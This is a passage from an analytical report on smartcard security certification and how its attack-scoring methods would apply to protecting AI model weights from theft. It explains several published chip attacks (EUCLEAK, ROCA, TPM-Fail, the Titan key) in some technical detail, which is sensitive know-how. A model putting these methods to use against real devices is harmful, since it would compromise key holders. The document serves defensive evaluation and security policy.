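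Public-key programs also use blinding, which randomises the numbers before the calculation and removes the effect afterwards. Neither defence is sufficient. ENISA warns that machine-learning attacks suit RSA particularly well, because a model trained on one chip may be able to recover another chip's key from a single recording. Electromagnetic measurements close to one part of the circuit can also reveal information that can't be seen in the chip's total power use, so a chip that withstands power analysis may still fail.

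### Test modes, random numbers and software

Chip makers build in test functions to find defective chips at the factory. They disable these functions before delivery because an attacker might use them to read out the memory or reset the error counters that would otherwise block the card. The evaluator tries to reactivate the functions, perhaps by inducing a fault or editing the circuit.

Other defences depend on the random-number generator. If an attacker can hold its output at a constant value, the masks stop changing and ordinary power analysis works again. The check on the active shield may fail for the same reason. Attackers can disturb the physical noise source with heat, light or voltage, tap its output, or recover the starting value from which a program calculates further numbers. Chips therefore test the noise source continuously and protect the starting value, but these tests cannot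 detect that another chip is producing the same sequence.

The noise source is easier to evaluate in a security chip than in most products. Patel (2026), in *SoK*, draws on experience evaluating network and server products, where the noise source often sits in another company's chip. The vendor then cannot document it, and the product may have no supported way to output the raw data the evaluator needs. A security-chip maker designed its own noise source and can supply a sample that outputs this data.

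Software attacks need little more than a computer and a card reader. The evaluator sends commands that are too long, out of order or copied from an earlier session. For example, card protocols include a command for recovering from a transmission error. If an attacker sends it before any real exchange, a badly programmed card may reply with whatever its memory buffer last held. On a card with several applications, the evaluator also loads a hostile one and tries to reach the others' data. Developers defend against these attacks with ordinary good programming. They check the length and sequence of commands, clear buffers, and keep applications strictly separate. ENISA is less tolerant of these software errors than of weaknesses to physical attack, and the developer generally has to correct any that the evaluator finds before the product can pass.

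### Open samples and known secrets

ENISA's guideline is that testing a new chip from scratch should take about three person-months once the vulnerability analysis is complete. Testing a product built on a certified chip should take one to three person-months, depending on the complexity of the platform, because the laboratory can reuse the chip's results. A laboratory may depart from these figures if it gives the certification body its reasons. Three person-months divided evenly among the seven kinds of attack described above would leave about nine working days for each.

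Open samples, which have some of the chip's protections turned off, help the evaluator use those days well. A laser attack has at least five settings: the position, width, colour and energy of the beam, and the moment at which it fires. On the finished chip, the evaluator would have to search through combinations of these settings with the sensors and software defences active, and might destroy many chips. Weak spots are easier to find on an open sample. The developer may not alter the circuit itself to make one, because the evaluator would then learn little about the real product. After finding the weak spots, the evaluator attacks the finished chip.

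Samples with known secrets also save time, because an evaluator who knows the key can see at once whether the first few recovered bytes are right, then stop and estimate how long the rest would take. Some side-channel attacks also require the evaluator to learn how the chip behaves with known keys before recovering an unknown one. Merle adds that special samples are used to calibrate the equipment. A failed attack on the finished chip is stronger evidence that the protections work if the same equipment has already extracted a key from an unprotected version.

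Real attackers may not have such samples, so the evaluator scores the attack both with and without them and normally takes the lower total. In the scoring example, the hardened chip scored 32 without open samples. Suppose open samples cut the search from over a month to under a week and the number of chips from about 20 to fewer than 10, which removes four points. If the developer guards the samples as sensitive, obtaining them adds five points, so the second total is 33 and the chip passes with 32. If any customer can get them by signing a non-disclosure agreement, obtaining them adds only two points, so the second total is 30 and the chip fails.

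The correction gives developers a reason to control their test samples strictly. It also relies partly on their word. If an attack would be impractical without special samples, and those samples are not public, it counts as impractical once the developer formally states that no chip in the field offers the same function to its users. To close one loophole, ENISA makes the evaluation consider "sibling products", similar chips on the market with fewer protections, because an attacker could buy one and practise on it.

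ENISA requires the laboratory to describe the planned attack and estimate both scores before it asks for the samples, so that using them doesn't become a routine shortcut. The developer and the certification body must agree. A request that isn't for a particular attack should be refused.

### The report and the decision

The laboratory scores every attack that succeeded, and the easiest one decides the result. If the certification body agrees, the laboratory may skip an attack that would clearly score above the target, but it must still record the weakness as a residual vulnerability.

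The laboratory sends its technical report to the certification body, which checks the reasoning and decides whether to certify the chip. Patel points out that the public gets only the security target and a summary certification report. Readers can therefore learn that a chip resisted attack, but not which attacks the laboratory tried or how close they came to succeeding. A laboratory that later evaluates a product built on the same chip receives a special version of the technical report.

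An evaluation takes longer than one would expect from the testing budget. According to the Joint Interpretation Library, six months is achievable for a software product on a chip whose evaluation results are already available. That plan assumes unlimited evaluators, punctual and well-trained developers, a familiar type of application and no serious problems. *Chain of trust* (Janovsky, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2024) reports that most Common Criteria evaluations cost hundreds of thousands of euros.

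### Why AVA_VAN.5 is mostly a smartcard level

Smartcards and their chips account for about a third of all Common Criteria certificates. Janovsky and colleagues put the share at 32 per cent of 5,394 certified products in November 2023, and a later count on the sec-certs statistics page *Common Criteria* puts it at 32.8 per cent. The share is larger at higher assurance levels. Janovsky and colleagues found that 72 per cent of active certificates at EAL4 or above were for smartcards. For AVA_VAN.5, Slegers calculated a share of 98 per cent since 1999 and 92 per cent over the five years to 2017, although some entries did not state their level.

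More recent entries show the same pattern. The Common Criteria Portal's *Certified Products* list for 18 February 2026 contains 727 products in the smartcard category. Of the 87 newest with a legible level, 72 have AVA_VAN.5, either listed by name or included in EAL6. In six other categories, including databases, firewalls and data protection, only 14 of 123 products reach it.

The design of the chips explains much of this. A security chip has few functions and interfaces, so an evaluator can examine each one, and its code is short enough for a person to read closely. Security chips also tend to be made with older manufacturing processes than the newest processors, partly because the flash memory they need is hard to make at the smallest sizes. The larger structures are easier to photograph, probe and hit with a laser, and laboratories have years of experience with them. This makes the evaluation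 more thorough, but it does not make the chip more secure, because it helps attackers too.

The exceptions on the Portal's list suggest that having few functions matters most. Of the 14 products outside the smartcard category, 11 are data diodes or similar gateways, which do little except let data through in one direction. The smartcard category, by contrast, includes Apple's payment authentication on four large general-purpose devices: a phone, a watch, a headset and a desktop computer. Those four certificates are only at EAL2, with additions that do not raise the AVA_VAN level. An older manufacturing process does not seem essential, since Qualcomm has AVA_VAN.5 certificates for small security processors inside its Snapdragon phone chips, which use some of the most advanced processes available.

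Demand also explains part of the concentration. Under the international recognition agreement, countries can treat most certificates at EAL3 or higher as EAL2, unless the product follows a jointly developed protection profile. Patel adds that the United States has dropped assurance levels and instead checks each product against the exact requirements for its type. A firewall maker who sells worldwide may therefore gain little from an AVA_VAN.5 evaluation, while passport and payment-card buyers commonly ask for one. Few larger products have passed at this level, but we cannot infer from this how many would fail if their makers tried.

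## What certified chips have missed, and how certificates are kept up

In September 2024 Roche, a researcher at NinjaLab, a small French company that tests secure elements, published a way to extract private keys from Infineon security chips that had passed evaluation at the highest level. Infineon is one of the largest manufacturers, and the flaw had been in its cryptographic library for about 14 years. *EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024) estimates that the library went through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations in that time, at AVA_VAN.4 for one kind of chip and AVA_VAN.5 for the others.

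### The flaw in Infineon's signatures

The flaw affects ECDSA, a widely used method of signing data with a private key. For each signature, the chip picks a fresh random number, called a nonce, and calculates

*s* = *k*⁻¹(*h* + *rd*) mod *N*

where *d* is the private key, *k* is the nonce, *h* is a digest of the message and *N* is a fixed public number. The signature consists of *r* and *s*, which anyone may see. Someone who learns the nonce of a single signature can rearrange the formula and calculate the key, so the chip has to guard the nonce as closely as the key itself.

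*k*⁻¹ is the modular inverse of the nonce, meaning the number that gives 1 when multiplied by *k* modulo *N*. Infineon's library found it with the extended Euclidean algorithm, which repeats a division step until the remainder is 0. The number of divisions depends on the number being inverted. If *N* is 101, inverting 50 takes two divisions, because 101 divided by 50 leaves 1, and 50 divided by 1 leaves 0. Inverting 62 takes seven. Someone who times the calculation therefore learns something about the secret. In Infineon's version, the individual divisions also took different amounts of time, and an antenna held close to the chip could pick up these differences. An attacker could combine them with the number of divisions to work out the number the chip was inverting.

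As a precaution, Infineon's chip multiplied the nonce by a random 32-bit mask before inverting it, so the measurements revealed only the masked value. But a 32-bit mask has about 4.3 billion possible values, few enough for a computer to search. Infineon later fixed the library by making the mask as long as the nonce, which is 256 bits for the usual keys.

### From an open card to a YubiKey

Roche's main target was the YubiKey 5Ci, a small device for logging in to websites. It is hard to study because its owner can neither choose nor read the keys inside. So Roche bought a Feitian A22, a cheap programmable smartcard with a similar Infineon chip and its own EAL5+ certificate. On this card, Roche could set the key and compare it with the signals. The card could also check signatures, which involves no secret. Infineon had left the mask out of that calculation, so the algorithm was easy to observe.

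The project took two years, with long pauses. A first version of the attack failed in 2023 and Roche gave up, then started again in early 2024. NinjaLab validated the attack on the open card in March and on the YubiKey in April. The YubiKey attack needed about 40 signatures for each key, and recording them takes a few minutes. Roche estimates that an attacker would need the device for less than an hour, including opening and closing the case, although NinjaLab did not work out how to reseal the case without leaving signs.

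The remaining analysis took about 24 hours, and the attacker can do it after returning the device. Most of that time went to matching signals by hand, and Roche expects automation to bring it below an hour. The attacker has to record new signals for every key, and a YubiKey holds a separate key for each website. If the YubiKey is a second step after a password, the attacker also needs the password.

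NinjaLab extracted keys only from the YubiKey and the open card, both of which use Infineon's oldest affected chip family. On a newer chip, the Optiga Trust M, Roche confirmed the same timing differences while the chip checked signatures. He saw a similar pattern on Infineon's trusted platform module (TPM), a security chip for computers, but did not prove it was exploitable. Infineon neither confirmed nor denied that these products were vulnerable, but it developed the fix. The flaw also affected Yubico's YubiHSM 2, a small hardware security module.

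### How the attack would score

Certification bodies keep their ratings confidential, so the scores below are only an illustration based on Roche's account. Where an entry is doubtful, the last column gives the score more favourable to the chip.

| Factor | Identification | Exploitation | In the chip's favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Over one month: 5 | Under one day: 3 | 6 + 4 |
| Expertise | Expert: 5 | Proficient: 2 | 7 + 4 |
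| Knowledge | Public: 0 | Public: 0 | 0 + 0 |
| Samples | Fewer than 10: 0 | Fewer than 10: 0 | 0 + 0 |
| Equipment | Specialised: 3 | Specialised: 4 | 3 + 4 |
| Open samples | Public: 0 | Not applicable | 0 |
| **Total** | **13** | **9** | **28** |

The main estimate is 22 points, below the 25 needed for AVA_VAN.4 and far below the 31 needed for AVA_VAN.5. Several entries are debatable. The work may have taken more than four months, excluding the pauses, and it drew on signal measurement and cryptography, which an evaluator might count as two fields of expertise. The recording and the 24-hour analysis together take slightly more than a day.

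It is also unclear whether someone with ordinary training could repeat the attack. *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (Kondziela, 2025) describes an attempt at the security company NCC Group. Kondziela built an antenna and captured the relevant signals within two weeks, but ran out of time before recovering a key. The attempt does not settle the rating, because Kondziela had only NinjaLab's published report, while the scoring rules are written for an attacker who has a step-by-step script.

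The equipment entry may be too high. Roche's basic bench cost about €10,000, including the computer. For the YubiKey, NinjaLab added an oscilloscope that cost about €30,000 more, which puts the equipment in the specialised band. Roche is confident the cheaper oscilloscope would have been enough. If so, each tool counts as standard equipment, and the total falls from 22 to 18.

The chip fails AVA_VAN.5 on all of these readings. At 28 points it would still pass AVA_VAN.4, the level claimed for Infineon's TPMs, so it is less certain that the TPMs fail their level.

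### Why 80 evaluations did not find it

The flaw was within the scope of Infineon's certificates, which covered the chip together with its optional cryptographic library. The evaluators could read the library's source code. Variation in how long a calculation on a secret number takes is a well-known warning sign, and Roche noticed it without access to the source code.

The 80 evaluations were not all independent. Roche's figures for the four affected chip families total 77 certification reports and 27 maintenance reports, and one laboratory, TÜViT, carried out all the evaluations. Laboratories also reuse earlier results when a manufacturer submits a revised chip. If an evaluator had once accepted the masked inversion as safe, later evaluators would have had little reason to check it again.

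Published research may have encouraged that view. Roche found no earlier side-channel attack on this form of the algorithm and quotes a 2020 paper that considered it safe for that reason. Because the technical reports are confidential, outsiders cannot tell whether TÜViT overlooked the timing differences or saw them and judged the mask sufficient.

### ROCA, TPM-Fail and the Titan key

An attacker could exploit an earlier flaw in Infineon's library without access to the chip. *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack* (Nemec, Sys and colleagues, 2017) described the flaw, now known as ROCA. An RSA key depends on two large secret primes, and only their product is public. To find primes quickly, the library built each one as *p* = *k*·*M* + (65537*ᵃ* mod *M*), where *M* is the product of many small primes and the chip chose *k* and *a* at random. This left so few possibilities that an attacker could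 recover the primes from the public key. The researchers estimated that this would take one processor core at most 97 days for a 1,024-bit key and about 141 years for a 2,048-bit key. An attacker can divide that work among thousands of rented cores. Estonia alone had about 750,000 affected identity cards.

A laboratory could have exposed ROCA by generating 20 keys and dividing each public modulus by 11. The number 65,537 leaves a remainder of 10 when divided by 11, and every power of it leaves either 1 or 10. Because *M* is a multiple of 11, each of the secret primes also leaves 1 or 10, and so does their product, the public modulus. An ordinary RSA modulus can leave any remainder from 1 to 10, so the chance that a sound generator would produce 20 keys with only 1s and 10s is about one in 100 trillion.

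Certified products contained the faulty library, but it is unclear whether evaluators were supposed to look for this kind of flaw. If certificates at the time excluded the mathematical strength of algorithms, as BSI's do now, evaluators may not have examined how the library chose primes, even though the code that did this was within the evaluation boundary.

TPM-Fail, which Moghimi, Sunar and colleagues disclosed in 2019, is closer to EUCLEAK. They measured how long TPMs took to sign and found that the time depended on the nonce. They recovered a private key from an STMicroelectronics chip certified at EAL4+, using fewer than 40,000 timings. A TPM's certificate usually covers the chip and its firmware together, as Roche notes, so this one very probably covered the signing function. An evaluator could have found the leak with software and a clock. They also recovered a server's key over a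 network, but that attack targeted Intel's TPM, which is firmware and not a separate security chip.

The 2021 attack on Google's Titan security key took more work. In a talk on both NinjaLab attacks, Roche (2025) explains that the team used acid to open the package of the key's NXP chip. They then recorded about 6,000 signatures over six hours with equipment worth about €12,000, and spent another six hours processing the recordings. The chip did not blind the nonce during the main calculation of the signature, and its emissions revealed some of the nonce's bits.

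As with EUCLEAK, the team worked out the attack on an open card, a related NXP product certified at EAL5+ in 2015, and also extracted a key from that card. The certificate does not cover the Titan key, so the attack on the Titan key does not show that the certificate was wrong. An evaluator with the card's source code could have seen that the blinding was missing. But the attack came six years after certification, longer than a certificate now normally lasts, and attack methods had improved in the meantime.

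### What happens to a certificate after a discovery

A certificate records a judgement made on the day it was issued, and the rules provide several ways to update it. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024), an EUCC certificate can last longer than the usual five years only if the national authority approves. The certification body may review a certificate before it expires, at the holder's request or for another good reason, and may ask the laboratory to evaluate the product again. BSI (2025) reminds certificate holders that they must report newly detected vulnerabilities to the certification body.

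The procedure depends on what has changed:

| Situation | Procedure | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| The product is the same, but attacks have improved | Reassessment | The certification body confirms, renews or withdraws the certificate |
| The developer makes a change that does not weaken the assurance | Maintenance | The certificate continues without a new evaluation of the security functions |
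| The developer repairs an exploitable flaw | Re-evaluation | The certification body issues a new certificate if the repaired product passes |

If a product fails reassessment, the certification body should withdraw the certificate, but it can issue another with a different scope. It can also suspend a certificate while the holder works on a remedy.

The European Commission made clear in December 2025 that fixing an exploitable flaw counts as a major change, so the repaired version needs a new evaluation. Because products sold under a certificate must be identical to the one the laboratory evaluated, until the new evaluation ends the manufacturer can offer either a certified product with a known flaw or a repaired product without a certificate. Annex IV of the regulation, reproduced on the website Lexaris, partly solves this problem. It allows the original certification to include the developer's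 process for issuing patches, and the developer can then apply patches under that process.

Many security chips cannot be patched once they are in use. Yubico blocks firmware updates on its keys for security reasons, so only keys shipped with version 5.7 or later are free of the flaw. Withdrawing a certificate does not fix these chips, so they have to be replaced. heise online's *Yubikey cloning attack* reports that Yubico refused individual customers' requests to exchange their keys because it considered the risk low.

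### BSI's response to EUCLEAK

NinjaLab told Infineon, BSI and ANSSI about the flaw in April 2024, more than four months before publication. In early July, while the flaw was still confidential, a new certificate for part of the oldest chip family removed all the cryptographic libraries from its scope. The hardware remained certified, but anyone who built a product on it could no longer rely on the certificate to cover Infineon's signing code.

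BSI then certified three Infineon TPMs with repaired software, according to heise online's *EUCLEAK*. BSI's public list of certified products, *Zertifizierte Produkte*, dates one of these certificates to 9 October 2024, nearly six months after NinjaLab's report. BSI told heise online that manufacturers could update some of the other products, but users might have to handle the rest through risk management. Here, risk management means accepting the flaw and limiting what an attacker could gain from it.

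The public learned little about which products were affected. Swissbit acknowledged the flaw in one of its login keys in *Security Advisory SB-2024-01* (2024), but Secorvo (2024), a German security consultancy, observed that most of the manufacturers that might be affected had said nothing. Roche (2025) reported in a conference talk, *EUCLEAK*, that Infineon had still made no public statement by March 2025.

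Some new certificates still cover old versions of the library. In December 2025 BSI certified an Infineon chip at AVA_VAN.5 until December 2030. Customers can order it with version 2.09.002 of the elliptic-curve library, which Roche lists as a replacement, or with 2.07.003 or 2.08.007, which Roche lists as affected. BSI's 2025 certificate for another Infineon chip covers one replacement version and three affected ones.

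Infineon issued new manuals for the two older versions of the first chip's library in September 2025, over a year after the manual for the replacement. BSI's verdict holds only if developers follow Infineon's instructions, so the older versions may have passed because the new manuals tell developers how to avoid the attack. Infineon supplies the manuals only to customers, so a buyer of a finished product has to ask which version it contains and whether its software follows the current instructions, because "AVA_VAN.5" indicates neither.

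### How a flaw spreads through other certificates

A flaw in a chip can affect every certified product built on it. Tracing those products is slow because the information is scattered across thousands of documents written for human readers. *sec-certs* (2023), a study by the same research group as *Chain of trust*, automated part of the task. Its software matches certified products with entries in the US National Vulnerability Database and extracts the references between certificates.

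Janovsky and colleagues examined these references more closely, partly because of ROCA. Smartcards use them most, since manufacturers build a card in certified layers to save money. Almost all the direct references were real connections, either to a component or to an earlier version of the product. Indirect references are less reliable, because a product may use only a small part of a component two layers below it. A certification body can therefore use a map of references to decide where to look, but somebody still has to check each product.

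German identity cards show why that check matters. Cards issued between 2013 and 2020 contain chips from the affected family, but BSI told heise online that they were safe from the attack because German documents do not combine these chips with Infineon's library. Large card manufacturers usually write their own cryptographic code, as Roche points out, while several smaller developers of passport software use Infineon's. A map that linked products only by their chip would mark both groups as at risk. Janovsky and colleagues note that software cannot yet reliably identify the boundaries of certified products, because the certification documents describe them in such complex language.

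### Whether certification failed

Nitrokey, which sells login keys without Infineon chips, concluded that certifications are "overrated" and that open-source products have advantages over them. It has a commercial interest in saying so. Still, if the illustrative score is even roughly right, the AVA_VAN.5 verdicts on Infineon's library were wrong for 14 years. Regular reassessment would probably not have helped much. It can catch a product that no longer resists known attacks, but an evaluator who has already accepted a piece of code may well accept it again.

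EUCLEAK counts against the certificate despite the usual reply that the attack requires the device, considerable skill and expensive equipment. AVA_VAN.5 is a claim about attackers who have all three, and an owner of model weights has to plan for them. Swissbit rates the attack's severity at 4.9 out of 10. For logging in, Roche sensibly advises people to keep using affected keys, because the keys still protect against phishing, a much more common threat. The reply about equipment and skill doesn't work for ROCA, since that attack needed only a public key.

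A better defence of certification is that nobody has shown a more reliable way to find such flaws. Specialists needed two years to find and exploit this one from outside. Roche declined Infineon's offer of a repaired chip to test, because the repair would be hard to confirm without the source code, and left the check to the evaluation laboratory.

All four flaws were also in public-key calculations, and none of the attacks involved defeating a chip's shields or rewiring its circuits. But this may reflect what outside researchers can afford to test, since equipment for recording a chip's emissions costs far less than the tools for rewiring it.

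We cannot infer from these cases how often certification fails. Laboratories do not publish how many flaws they find and developers correct before a certificate is issued, so we cannot compare the failures with the successes. Researchers also have not attacked a matched group of uncertified chips with equal effort. And we know only of flaws that somebody found and chose to publish. ROCA went unnoticed for at least five years and EUCLEAK for 14, so other flaws of similar age may well exist in chips that hold valid certificates today.

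Evidence about real thefts is even thinner, and the lack of reported thefts is only weak evidence that none have happened. The researchers demonstrated these attacks on their own devices, whereas a criminal or an intelligence service that used one would have good reason to keep it secret. The victim might not notice, because an extracted key produces valid signatures and the owner still has the original device. Some login keys include a counter that rises with every use, which lets a website detect a copy when the count goes backwards, but only if the website checks it.

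## How model weights differ from a card's key

A bank card protects a short key that stays inside one small chip, and the issuer can cancel the key if it is stolen. Model weights are billions of times larger, run on many chips at once and cannot be cancelled after a theft. The possible thieves also include states, which can spend far more than a card criminal. A chip that is secure enough for a bank card may therefore not be secure enough for weights, and part of the protection has to come from the building that houses it.

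### Size

An encryption key is often 32 bytes long. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, about 31 billion times as much. Secure elements typically have between a few hundred kilobytes and a few megabytes of memory. At two megabytes per chip, storing the weights would take 500,000 secure elements, and those chips would be far too slow to run the model. One small, heavily tested chip therefore cannot hold the weights, although it can still hold the key that encrypts them.

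The weights' size also helps the defender. A thief can copy a 32-byte key onto paper or hide it in one message, but a terabyte takes time to send. For SL4, RAND recommends hardware, such as bandwidth-limited cables, that caps the data leaving the protected machines each year at a small share of the weights' size, for example 5 per cent. At that rate, sending a full copy would take 20 years.

But a thief may not need a full copy. Models still perform decently with only four bits per weight, which halves the terabyte, and in some designs a quarter of the weights might provide dangerous capabilities. RAND therefore advises developers to assume that a useful copy is at least ten times smaller than the full model. If the developer sets the 5 per cent limit from the full terabyte, a thief could extract a useful copy of 100 gigabytes in two years.

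The limit also restricts legitimate use. Five per cent of a terabyte per year is about 1,600 bytes per second, or roughly 400 tokens of text per second shared by all users of a protected site. Some of the experts RAND interviewed considered such limits extremely useful and cheap, while others thought they would not work and would seriously harm legitimate use.

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) also rely on a physical limit in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first draft of requirements for stopping the most capable states. They use the limit because it works even if nobody notices the theft, but they acknowledge that it works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs that have to be sent out.

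### Use

A smartcard uses its key inside the chip and sends out only the result, so nobody needs to read the key. Running a large model spreads its weights across many chips. NVIDIA's standard H100 accelerator has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a terabyte of weights needs at least 13 H100s, each holding its share in decrypted form while the model runs. A popular service also runs many copies of the model, and an attacker can choose the least protected one.

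The size of the weights makes some smartcard attacks unattractive. Differential power analysis recovers a key one byte at a time, which is quick for a 16-byte key, but recovering a trillion weights at one per second would take more than 31,000 years. A side-channel attacker would therefore target the short keys that decrypt the weights or sign attestation statements, and smartcard laboratories have long experience with such attacks. But someone who can read an accelerator's memory, or control the software on it, can copy the weights in bulk without recovering any key.

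The developer's own staff also need to work with the weights, both to change them during training and to examine them to understand how the model works. RAND notes that popular software for debugging and studying models gives users full access to the weights. At SL3, RAND would replace this access with restricted interfaces that let a researcher run or adjust the model but not simply copy it.

A properly calculated signature reveals nothing useful about the card's key, but a competitor can train an imitation of a model on its answers. Hardware that protects the weights cannot prevent this, because the developer sells those answers.

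### Loss

When a card is stolen, the issuer can block its key and send the customer a new card, but stolen weights keep working on any suitable hardware. A manufacturer can revoke a compromised accelerator's identity key so that nobody sends it more weights, but this does not affect weights the thief has already copied.

The theft of a model does less commercial damage as the model ages, because a rival gains little from one that is several generations old. But a model that can help someone build a weapon keeps that ability after better models come out. Thiergart and colleagues are mainly concerned with models that can automate AI research, because whoever steals one could use it to develop better models.

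### Scoring a theft of weights

If ENISA's master-key rule were applied to model weights, only identification points would count, because a single theft would be the whole loss. This is an extrapolation, since the rule is meant for cards.

Suppose that an accelerator's design is public and that the attacker needs no open samples. The most difficult attack that is still practical would score as follows:

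| Factor | Highest rating short of "not practical" | Identification points |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Over four months | 6 |
| Expertise | Multiple expert | 7 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public information | 0 |
| Samples of the product | More than 100 | 3 |
| Equipment | Multiple bespoke | 7 |
| Open samples | Not required | 0 |
| **Total** | | **23** |

If the packaging counts as part of the product and is very hard to remove, the total rises to 25. Both totals are well below 31, so any practical attack of this kind would make the accelerator fail AVA_VAN.5.

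Secret design information could raise the score. If the attack requires critical information, the total is 29, or 31 with the difficult packaging. If it requires critical+ information, which only a few individuals at the developer know, the total is at least 32. The accelerator could then pass because its maker guards documents well, but secrecy is weak protection against a state that can recruit its employees. Otherwise, the accelerator can pass only if every attack the laboratory finds is "not practical" in some respect, for example because it takes so long that the weights are no longer worth stealing.

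How well the master-key rule fits depends on the thief. A data-centre operator already has a machine that holds the weights and can develop the attack on it. The first successful attack yields the weights, so the operator does not need to repeat it. A burglar would more likely buy the same type of accelerator, practise on it, and then repeat the attack in the data centre. The practice machine does not contain the weights, so exploitation points should count in the burglar's case.

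If an accelerator were as resistant as the hardened chip in the earlier example, the burglar's attack would score 32 and the operator's only 20, so the accelerator would pass AVA_VAN.5 against the burglar but fail against the operator. Giving each accelerator its own key would not help, because every key gives access to the same weights.

The strict result is reasonable as a requirement, because the loss is total and permanent, but it makes the scale a poor way to compare products. An attack that costs €10 million and one that costs €500 million could both score 23, so a buyer could not tell which of two failing accelerators was more secure. The table also omits the work of obtaining the encrypted weights. A thief who has extracted the key still needs them, and may have to get hundreds of gigabytes out of the building.

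### Why "high attack potential" does not mean state-proof

"High" is the top category of the smartcard scale, but much stronger attackers exist. Thiergart and colleagues describe the attacker that SL5 has to stop, and the difference is large:

| | Top of the smartcard scale | Attacker in the SL5 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Time | More than four months | Years |
| People | Experts in at least two fields | About 1,000 people, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge |
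| Money | Several tools that cost over €200,000 each | Up to $1 billion |
| Other help | Whatever an attacker can buy, steal or obtain by collusion | A state's infrastructure, and access built up over decades |

The scale does not distinguish between attackers beyond its top row. Two specialists with two expensive machines and five months get the same points for time, expertise and equipment as the whole state operation. A chip can also pass despite a known attack that is far below the top row and that a state could easily afford, such as the one on the hardened chip.

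A thousand people working for two years also provide 8,000 times as much labour as the laboratory's three person-months of testing. A state would use some of them to target the developer's staff, software and suppliers instead of the chip. But even 1 per cent of the budget is $10 million, enough for dozens of specialised tools and a team to use them.

Some attacks that count as "not practical" are also affordable. At $30,000 per accelerator, for example, reaching the limit of 2,000 samples would cost $60 million, or 6 per cent of the assumed budget.

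RAND gives a further reason to distrust estimates of how much effort an attack takes. States reuse tools and methods across many operations, so a new attack may take them much less effort than it would take someone starting from nothing. A points table that counts the effort of developing those tools and methods will overstate the difficulty for a state that already has them.

The knowledge rating has a similar weakness, because it depends on how well the developer guards its documents. Experts surveyed by RAND gave the most capable states a more than 80 per cent chance of placing an agent as an employee in an average technology company with basic security. A chip maker with strict controls would be a harder target, but the smartcard score is based only on the assumption that guarded documents are difficult to get, which does not rule out a state getting them.

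Laboratories also cannot test for attacks known only to an intelligence agency. They can look for new methods, but a certificate mainly shows that the chip resists methods known to the laboratory and its colleagues. Certification at AVA_VAN.5 does not show that a state's attack would fail, but it still has value because it removes the easier attacks and may force the state to spend more or risk discovery elsewhere.

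Nobody knows exactly how much protection would be enough. Some of RAND's experts thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others believed no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable. Nevo argued in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that no existing facility could both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against the most capable states. This is not an independent opinion, since Nevo is also the first-named author of RAND's report.

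### What the hardware would have to do

At SL4, RAND wants enclaves to protect the weights while the model runs, and sets three conditions:

- The enclave must resist physical attack.
- The key that encrypts the weights must be created inside the enclave and never leave it.
- The enclave may run only signed code that someone has audited in advance, and this code may output only the model's answers.

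Each condition prevents an attack that the others allow. Signed code cannot stop someone who reads the memory with a probe, and physical protection does not help if an approved program can output the weights. The condition on keys prevents theft from a separate key store. It also makes large services harder to run, because each enclave would need its own encrypted copy of the weights.

RAND calls for simple, specialised hardware at every connection between the enclave and the outside. For example, the machines could send their monitoring logs through a one-way device called a data diode, so that an intruder cannot edit them afterwards. Data diodes with AVA_VAN.5 certificates are already on the market.

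RAND offers two ways to store weights at SL5: on a completely isolated network, or in a new kind of HSM that holds the weights themselves and can run and fine-tune the model but cannot output the weights. The hardware must enforce this restriction so that a faulty or malicious program cannot remove it. The developer would also have to prove mathematically that the most important hardware components are correct, and calculation time must not depend on the weights.

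The device would also need a tamperproof enclosure. RAND specifies "FIPS 140-3 Security Level 6" for it, presumably by mistake, since FIPS 140-3, the US and Canadian standard for cryptographic modules, has only four levels. The required strength of the enclosure is therefore unclear. RAND knew of no existing device of this kind and left open how such devices would exchange weights during training.

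Thiergart and colleagues instead list features that a future accelerator should have:

| Feature | Purpose |
|---|---|
| A dedicated secure element for keys | The computer that controls the accelerator cannot read the keys |
| A built-in identity key and attestation | The accelerator can prove what it is to the owner of the weights and to other accelerators |
| Memory isolation that the accelerator controls | An attacker who takes over the controlling computer still cannot read the weights |
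| Encrypted links between accelerators | Someone who taps the connections learns nothing useful |
| Signature checks on firmware and all other code | An unauthorised program cannot run and copy the weights |
| Tamper protection for the computing cores and memory | The accelerator detects a physical attack on decrypted data and may erase the data |

Signature checks alone are not enough, because an attacker might combine approved operations to leak the weights. The accelerator would have to enforce an approved order of operations, or run only larger programs that someone has checked as a whole.

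The secure element is the part most like a smartcard, since it would do the same job as the chip in a bank card. Tamper protection is a much larger task because it has to cover every place where the accelerator handles decrypted data. Thiergart and colleagues note that makers of current accelerators exclude physical attacks from their security claims. Manufacturers must also plan these features years ahead, because they cannot add them once the chip's design is in production.

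The draft is much less specific about testing. It requires FIPS 140-3 Level 3 for the devices that encrypt traffic between sites, but sets no comparable level for the accelerator's secure element. Buyers are to test a sample of accelerators before accepting them, for example by checking that the accelerator rejects unsigned code. A smartcard laboratory would make similar checks and then spend months trying to defeat the protections. Without those attacks, a buyer learns that the features work in normal use but not how well they resist an attacker.

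These requirements have started to enter official discussions. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, included a talk by Thiergart on the SL5 draft in the agenda for its July workshop on data centre security. The agenda also lists talks on a RAND standard for SL3 and a framework from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

### Guards, shielded racks and screened staff

Until such accelerators exist, the building has to provide some of the resistance that a smartcard chip provides for itself. The smartcard scale assumes that the attacker can take the chip home and work on it without interruption. The general Common Criteria method includes a factor for limits on an attacker's access, called "window of opportunity". ENISA replaces this factor with the number of samples, because card thieves face no such limits. In a data centre, guards limit an attacker's access to the machines.

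Thiergart and colleagues base their facility on US government rules for rooms that hold highly classified intelligence. The walls, floor and ceiling form one continuous barrier, and people enter through pairs of interlocking doors. Guards must respond to intrusion alarms within 5 or 15 minutes, depending on how the material is stored. The EUCLEAK attack required access to a login key for most of an hour, so guards who arrived that quickly would probably interrupt a similar attack. A thief could take the accelerator away, but staff would notice it was missing, and the owner could stop sending weights to it.

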